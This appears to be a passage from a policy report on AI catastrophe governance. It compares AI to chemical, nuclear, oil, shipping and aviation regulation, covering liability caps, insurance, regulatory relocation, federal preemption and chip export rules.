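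Theft calls for similar caution, because a thief can also remove the safeguards. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that nuclear operators can be liable for harm other people cause if the operator's security was inadequate. They argue that AI companies should likewise stay responsible for misuse of their systems.

### Planning outside the fence

Chemical safety laws require plans for accidents that spread beyond the site. Under the Seveso Directive, the authorities write an external emergency plan using information from the upper-tier operator, and they must test it at least every three years. People living nearby must receive instructions on what to do in an accident without having to ask for them. For a chlorine leak, the instructions are usually to go indoors and shut the windows. The United States began requiring local emergency plans in 1986, two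 years after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India.

The American AI laws require large developers to describe how they will respond to incidents, but they don't require anyone to plan how to protect people outside the company. Such a plan would also be harder to write for an AI model than for a chemical plant. A chlorine cloud moves downwind and reaches a limited number of streets, while a model that can break into a common web browser threatens everyone who uses that browser.

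Outside defenders can still prepare for some attacks in detail. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a flaw, they publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, when given this task, produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer. No AI developer can now take that ability away from people who have the weights, but browser makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

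That shifts much of the work to people who had no say in the model's release. Security teams were under strain after a run of serious software flaws in October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes this as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs. He also expects discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before they level off. Overworked teams may be coping, but they have little spare capacity to deal with a much better model.

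Developers could help by telling defenders early what a new model can do, just as the operator of a chlorine plant tells the local authority what is in its tanks. But defenders would have much less time to act on the information. European authorities have up to two years to write an external plan after the operator sends them the information. Based on the recent figures for hacking, software companies, hospitals and water utilities would have four to seven months.

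## Can AI catastrophes be insured like industrial accidents?

Some attacks will succeed however well hospitals and water utilities prepare, and someone will have to pay for the damage. In industry, liability (a firm's legal duty to compensate the people it harms) and insurance usually determine who pays. They also support the safety plan. A chlorine plant's owner who could lose $50 million in court after a leak has a reason to replace worn hoses even if no inspector is due. If the owner buys insurance, the insurer has the same reason to prevent a leak, because it pays the victims if gas escapes. It may send an engineer to examine the hoses, charge more for a badly run site, or refuse to cover it.

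Insurance can also make a firm more careless, because someone else will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can limit it by monitoring the firm, but few insurers could tell a good AI safeguard from a bad one, and hardly any cover AI catastrophes.

### When the loss is bigger than the firm

California's law treats property damage of more than $1 billion in one incident as a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has assets of $200 million and a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year would cut that chance to 1%.

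The safeguard saves society an average of $10 million a year (1% × $1 billion), twice what it costs. But the developer can't lose more than the $200 million it has, so the safeguard saves the developer an average of only $2 million a year (1% × $200 million). Because that is less than the safeguard costs, a developer that cared only about money wouldn't buy it.

More generally, if a firm has assets *A* and could cause a larger loss *L*, a safeguard that lowers the probability of that loss by *d* is worth *d* × *L* to society as a whole but only *d* × *A* to the firm. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof" because a court can't collect money the firm doesn't have, and regulatory fines have the same limit.

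Now suppose the law makes the developer insure the full $1 billion. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $20 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it, so the developer gains by spending the $5 million. This incentive depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the safeguard works. If it can't, it charges $20 million either way, and the developer has less reason to buy the safeguard than it had without insurance.

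The largest developers could pay for a $1 billion loss themselves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a sudden bill of $20 billion, that several smaller developers probably couldn't, and that OpenAI's position was unclear. Those judgments rest on finances from mid-2025. OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, and by the end of November 2026 its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to The Wall Street Journal, though it was still making large losses.

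### What makes a risk insurable?

Insurers like risks such as house fires because they have seen enough fires to calculate how often they happen, one house usually burns without the others, and no house costs more to rebuild than the insurer can afford.

AI catastrophes fail the first test, since none has happened and each new AI model differs from the last. Insurers can sometimes manage without data on past losses by modelling how a loss would happen, as they do for hurricanes and nuclear accidents, but nobody can yet do this nearly as well for the failures of language models.

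The second test, independence, matters because it lets an insurer predict its total bill. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of having to pay more than $20 million is below 0.2%. But suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the only danger is a flaw that would hit them all at once. The average is still $10 million a year, but there is now a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion bill. An insurer with $100 million in reserve could go bankrupt, even though that reserve would be safe if the losses were independent.

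An insurer can pass the third test by writing a limit into the policy, but this caps only what the insurer pays, not the harm. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of cover in total, which seems to be the most commercial insurers will provide. That is twenty times California's threshold, but a severe pandemic can cost trillions.

### How Congress made reactors insurable

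Nuclear power failed much the same tests in the 1950s. Power companies wouldn't build reactors without insurance, and insurers wouldn't offer enough of it. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for an accident to $560 million and had the government cover $500 million of that. WASH-740 had just estimated that property damage could reach $7 billion, so Congress knew that the money might cover less than a tenth of the harm.

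The act now relies mainly on the industry's own money. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these sums for an accident at one reactor:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners | About $750 million |
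| Anything above the total of $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, sells the first layer. Sites with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million for it in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.22% of the cover. After a severe release, the owners must give up most of their legal defences, which makes it easier for victims to claim.

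The first layer worked well after Three Mile Island. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has reached the second layer. Owners could spread their payments over more than six years, which might leave victims waiting.

A very large accident would exceed all the layers. The Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the Japanese government had to intervene. The cap for a similar accident at three American reactors would be about $48 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Defenders reply that victims get a reliable source of money, which they wouldn't have if they sued a bankrupt company.

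The second layer would be hard to copy for AI because there are so few developers. If six developers each promised $158 million, they would raise $948 million, less than the damage in the smallest property catastrophe that California's law covers. Each would have to promise $2.5 billion to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion.

### Losses above the cap and across the border

Federal law also capped oil companies' liability when the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. The liable company owed at most $75 million in damages, plus the cost of cleaning up, unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP waived the limit, and the disaster cost it about $65 billion, including the clean-up and fines. BP had insured itself through a subsidiary that covered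 up to $700 million, about 1% of the final cost.

The victims were lucky that BP was rich enough to pay, which it did partly by selling oilfields and other property. A small driller would have gone bankrupt. The liability cap has since risen with inflation to about $168 million, but is still a tiny fraction of such a loss.

The Soviet Union paid other countries nothing for the damage from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and it hadn't joined either of the international treaties on nuclear liability. Wind carried radioactive material from the reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, across much of Europe, and rain washed some of it onto British hills. The British government restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and didn't lift the last restrictions until 2012. British taxpayers had to compensate the farmers.

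*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a three-layer compensation scheme for nuclear accidents that many Western European countries now share. Private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country with the reactor at least €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million. These minimums total €1.5 billion, which would have covered only a small part of the damage from Fukushima.

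No such treaty applies to AI, although an AI cyberattack could reach fifty countries in a day. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that governments trying to write such a treaty might disagree about what counts as an AI incident and how much coverage each level of harm requires.

In the nuclear industry, it was agreed in advance who would pay first after an accident, and money was set aside for it. But the industrial precedents didn't have full insurance against a loss with a known limit.

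### Insurers are excluding AI

All ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, but victims lose little because the Price-Anderson compensation scheme pays instead. Insurers have begun to exclude AI too, and no similar scheme exists to replace that coverage.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many insurers, prepared three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Another removes cover only for that last category, and the third removes it for injury or damage from a firm's products and finished work. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*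 (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who saw more and more insurers filing to use the exclusions, though it was too early to tell how widely they would use them.

Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. We can't tell how common these exclusions are without knowing how many policies lack one. British insurers seem less wary. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some are writing AI cover explicitly into their policies.

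*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions too, since businesses now use AI for tasks as different as writing advertisements and screening job applicants. If a builder asks a chatbot to check a calculation and the roof later falls in, a court may have to decide whether the collapse arose out of AI.

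These exclusions mostly affect ordinary losses. Catastrophes were largely uninsured already because, according to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. New insurers have started to sell AI cover, but for small and medium losses. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of California's threshold.

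### Should the law make developers insure?

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear scheme to frontier AI. The adapted scheme would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they could claim only from the developer and not, for example, from a hospital that had used its model. The law would cap the developer's liability well above what the company could pay itself, and require it to buy insurance. Trout suggests that raising the cap far beyond $200 billion wouldn't make developers much more careful. Since insurers can't cover nearly that much, the government would have to cover the rest.

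Trout's 2025 paper keeps much of this plan but changes the main reason for it. Trout now thinks limited assets are a smaller problem than competition and overconfidence. A developer that fears falling behind a rival this year may give little thought to a disaster that might never happen. An insurance premium makes the developer pay now for part of that risk. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the research.

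If the law made many companies buy about $100 million of general AI cover, Trout expects that insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them, and that the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries, as BP did. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover each for named catastrophes, which the policy couldn't exclude, and would bar them from insuring through their own subsidiaries.

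The market wouldn't supply this by itself. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10% of the limit each year, about 27 to 45 times the nuclear rate. Insurers might not offer cover much above $500 million. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, the government would force insurance companies to form a pool like American Nuclear Insurers.

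The members of a mutual insurer pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to object when one of them is careless. Nuclear operators have a mutual that accepts only members of INPO, the industry's inspection body, and uses INPO's findings to set premiums. But this mutual covers damage to the operators' own power stations, which they already wanted to avoid, while a pool of ordinary insurers covers harm to the public. That makes it weaker evidence for an AI mutual, which would mostly cover harm to strangers. Shared liability alone also achieved little, since operators became liable for one another's accidents in 1975 but, as Trout notes, set up no effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island.

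### Can insurers price a disaster that hasn't happened?

Trout argues that insurers have estimated the risk of nuclear accidents fairly well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. That is more than forty times as often as WASH-1400 estimated, and Trout cites a 1992 review as showing that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

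Over the longer record, however, severe meltdowns have happened at a rate within a factor of three of WASH-1400's estimate, but about 17 times less often than the insurers' figure implied. The insurers erred on the side of caution. A premium also has to cover costs and a margin for uncertainty, so it isn't a pure estimate of risk.

Before September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they then cut cover sharply or raised its price. Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout concludes that insurers cope even with uncertain dangers, but fail with those they haven't thought of. Requiring insurers to search for new AI dangers, as Trout suggests, would therefore be useful even if they priced them badly at first.

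A liability insurer can also save money without making anyone safer. Trout accepts that cyber insurers have sometimes hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information. Strict liability reduces this temptation because victims don't have to prove carelessness, so hiding evidence of it is less useful.

Developers may also expect the government to rescue them because the economy or the armed forces depend on their models. If the developer in the earlier example thought there was a 50% chance that the state would pay, the safeguard would be worth $1 million a year to it instead of $2 million. Trout thinks such a rescue is becoming more likely, though a disaster might bring harsh new regulation instead. Even if the government doesn't rescue the company, the developer avoids some of the cost of its accident if the government pays for emergency crews and relief.

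### What money can't repair

A payment can rebuild a factory, replace lost wages or support the family of someone who died, but it can't reverse the death or stop a virus made with a model's help from spreading. Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover a risk to humanity's existence, and suggests that the government could charge developers for such risks, in effect as a tax.

For harms like these, an insurer's inspections before an accident are worth more than its payment afterward. But even a good insurance inspector looks mainly for what could cost the insurer money. Suppose a developer has a $2 billion policy and could cause an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The insurer gains from any safeguard that makes the accident less likely, but not from one that would only reduce the damage to $10 billion, because it would pay $2 billion either way.

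Emergency shutdown procedures and early warnings to hospitals and software companies are often safeguards of that second kind. Insurers would probably not demand such measures, so the law would have to require them directly.

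## Can AI developers move out of a regulator's reach?

A law can require shutdown procedures and early warnings only from companies within its reach. An oil refinery's owner can't move it without abandoning the tanks, pipelines and dock, so the owner usually pays to comply with new rules. An AI developer seems much freer to move, because it could train its next model in another state, hire researchers abroad or copy a model to another country overnight. If moving is easy, strict safety laws could drive developers to places with weaker ones, and governments afraid of losing developers might relax their own laws.

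In practice the inputs that move fastest are of little use without the ones that move slowly.

| What a developer needs | How quickly it can move | Which government can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power | Often years for a large new site | The state and country where the site stands |
| Chips | Weeks, if no licence is needed | The country where they are, and the United States through export rules |
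| Researchers | Weeks for one person, much longer for a whole laboratory | The places where they live and work |
| Weights | Hours | Any government that can reach the people or computers holding them |
| Customers | They stay where they are | The governments of the places where they live |

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips in about four months. That was exceptionally fast, since waiting for a grid connection alone can take years. A developer that already rents data-centre space in several places can move a training run much sooner. A half-finished run for a trillion-parameter model might fill 14 terabytes, because the developer has to save the training algorithm's working numbers as well as the weights. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about three hours, but the developer then needs tens of thousands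 of idle chips at the other end to resume the run.

AI developers can move work between American states fairly easily, but moving it abroad is much harder. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, already trains models in Texas. A California law that covered only models trained in California would miss much of the industry.

Model weights are the easiest input to move, but a government can still control who uses a hosted model. According to CSIS, on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

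More governments can regulate an AI developer through its customers than in any other way. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, alleging that it had deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). They sued under consumer protection laws, which apply no matter where the developer trained the model.

### Ships that choose their regulator

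Shipowners have been able to choose their regulator for about a century. Every merchant ship registers in a country, its flag state, whose safety and labour laws apply on board. Many owners register in a country they have no other connection to, a practice critics call flying a flag of convenience. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage. A register earns a fee from each ship, which gives it a reason not to be strict.

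In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. European governments could inspect ships in their own ports, even though they couldn't change Liberian law. In 1982 fourteen national authorities agreed to do these inspections together under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding.

An inspector boards a foreign ship and compares its condition and papers with international conventions. If the ship is dangerous, the inspector can detain it until the owner repairs it. The result goes into a shared database, and inspectors visit more often if the ship or its flag state has a bad record. After repeated detentions, the member countries can ban the ship from all their ports. Inspectors are no more lenient with a ship whose flag state never signed a convention.

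Inspectors detained ships in about 9.5% of inspections in 2000 and roughly 4% in recent years. This fall only suggests that standards improved, because inspectors have also changed how they choose ships to inspect. But Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which both run open registers, now rank among the better-performing flags, so an open register can keep decent standards when ports check its ships.

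Port inspections can't do much about ships that never need to stop at a port that enforces them strictly. Since 2022, many of the tankers carrying Russian oil in breach of sanctions have been old and poorly insured, and some have changed flags repeatedly. They can still spill oil on the coasts they pass.

The *Deepwater Horizon* also had a Marshall Islands flag. The United States controlled drilling where the rig was working, and its officials had approved the plans for the well. But the Marshall Islands, as the flag state, was mainly responsible for the rig's safety as a vessel, and it had delegated its inspections to private companies. The US Coast Guard examined foreign rigs less thoroughly than American ones. After the explosion, Coast Guard investigators concluded that the Marshall Islands had effectively abdicated its inspection duties. They also found badly maintained electrical equipment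 and bypassed gas alarms. The flag didn't cause the blowout, which began in the well, but the United States had relied on another country's certificates for a rig within its own reach.

### When countries accept each other's certificates

An airliner would be almost useless if every country it landed in had to approve it from scratch. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the certificates meet international minimum standards.

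Since 1992 the FAA has checked whether foreign aviation authorities meet those standards. If an authority fails, its country's airlines can't add flights to the United States. Mexico failed in May 2021 and didn't regain its rating until September 2023. This puts pressure on the regulator, because its country's airlines lose business until it improves.

Recognizing another regulator's approval can also spread that regulator's mistakes. Most countries had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and the EU carried out its own review before letting it fly again.

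Ship safety standards fell when only the country of registration enforced them, and the Coast Guard's reliance on that country left the same gap in oversight of the rig. Port inspections and the FAA's checks did much more to keep standards up, because the country where the ship or aircraft was used could refuse it. Those countries could also enforce a common minimum standard agreed by treaty, but no treaty sets one for frontier models.

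### Threats to leave and actual moves

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later signed the European code. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that California's first frontier AI bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, but the governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and the next month it promised the state's attorney general that it would stay.

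Google and Meta have both withheld AI products from the EU, mainly because of privacy law, but neither moved its staff or data centres. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because the rules were too unpredictable.

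The best-documented reactions to the American frontier laws also do not involve developers leaving. Weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model that it rated High for cyber risk, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke OpenAI's own framework (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company asked California to add rules to the law. xAI sued over a different Californian law, on disclosing training data (*xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, Bloomberg Government, 2025).

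This is weak evidence that strict laws don't drive developers away. The duties in SB 53 are light, and the duties to write a framework in New York and Illinois haven't taken effect yet. Companies also don't have to disclose where they train a model or why, so a move could go unnoticed. The record does support scepticism when a company says it will leave, since the threat is easy to make and may persuade a legislature.

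### How three states came to the same law

A developer that moved from San Francisco to New York or Chicago would find nearly the same duties there. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025, before California acted, but the governor signed it that December with changes that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed in 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the shared approach as a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

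CSIS attributes the similarity to the people involved. State legislators coordinated their bills, the same few companies commented on all of them, and some of the same researchers and campaign groups worked on both the American laws and the European code. Shipping registers, by contrast, compete for owners. But the states also converged on what companies would accept, and New York dropped its audit requirement in the process. Competition between states may therefore still have affected how strict the laws are, even though they are similar.

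### Can Washington override the states?

A state can lose the power to regulate a developer that hasn't moved if federal law displaces the state's own. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). That attempt also failed.

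President Trump then tried to act without Congress, through an executive order in December 2025. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo that resulted from the order, created a team whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The team can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and restrict broadband funding for states that keep them. Two members of Congress asked for New York's RAISE Act to be put on the list, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

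The task force has to persuade a court to block a state law, because Congress hasn't passed a statute that overrides the states (Baker Botts). In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg). Colorado soon agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The equal protection argument wouldn't transfer easily to California's SB 53, which doesn't deal with discrimination. A claim that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce seems more plausible, since it affects models trained elsewhere and sold nationwide.

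The most detailed proposal in Congress is a 269-page bipartisan draft from June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also require audits of leading developers twice a year, more often than Illinois will. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible.

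If a federal law imposed real duties on AI developers, they could not escape those duties by moving from California to Texas. A federal ban on state laws that came without such duties would free developers from the state laws wherever they were.

### Reaching developers through their chips

The United States also has leverage over some developers that neither train models there nor need American customers, because they use American chips. Earlier export rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

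Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is:

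12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of full speed, 760 chips would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the state laws, so the rule applies far below the scale of frontier training. Splitting the work among linked data centres doesn't avoid the rule, because it counts them together. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

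A Chinese developer can't avoid the chip export rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule applies based on where the parent company has its headquarters. A shipowner using a flag of convenience faces no such headquarters test. American developers have much more freedom. The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying American companies if the supplier reports the sale, which leaves them a way to train models abroad.

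The Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If its models keep arriving about two months behind the best closed ones, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and nobody else publishes a better open-weight model in between, then with six months between releases the lag grows from two months to eight, averaging five. With a year between releases, the lag would average eight months, which would give defenders more time to prepare. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

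The rule is only one cause. Z.ai had already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Z.ai has also become more efficient. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

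Slower releases don't make a Chinese developer write a safety plan. The United States could require a plan as a condition of a chip licence, much as a port can require a foreign ship to meet international standards. That would work only while developers needed American chips, and each refused licence gives China another reason to make its own.

### Where the model is sold or where it is trained?

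The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and earns a fifth of it in the EU. Leaving that market would cost it $10 billion a year in sales. The Act's largest fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion in this case, so the developer would lose less by staying even if it paid the fine every year. A state with 1% of the customers has less leverage, but the $500 million in sales there still far exceeds the cost of writing a framework. The developer might leave, though, if the state demanded that it give up a model worth billions.

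Rules that apply only when a model is sold don't cover a developer that sells nothing. Suppose a developer trains a model in Texas and uses it only for its own research. It has no customers in Paris to lose and no product for the European Commission to withdraw. The model could still break into a French company's servers during a test. Coastal states face the same problem with a tanker that passes without entering port.

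To cover internal use, a law has to apply where the company works or where its computers are. SB 53 partly does this through its duties on internal deployment. California is also trying to reach internal work through the courts. On 15 November 2026, its attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

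Rules on the internal use of models are the easiest to avoid by relocating. A company that keeps a model to itself loses no sales by moving the work and bears only the cost of shifting people and computing. That cost can be small between states but is much larger between countries, because the developer would need power, a new site and continued access to American chips. A state can therefore regulate the sale of models fairly well on its own, but rules on internal use would be much more secure in federal law. The June draft would bar states from regulating model development for three years, so its federal duties would have to cover models that never leave the company.
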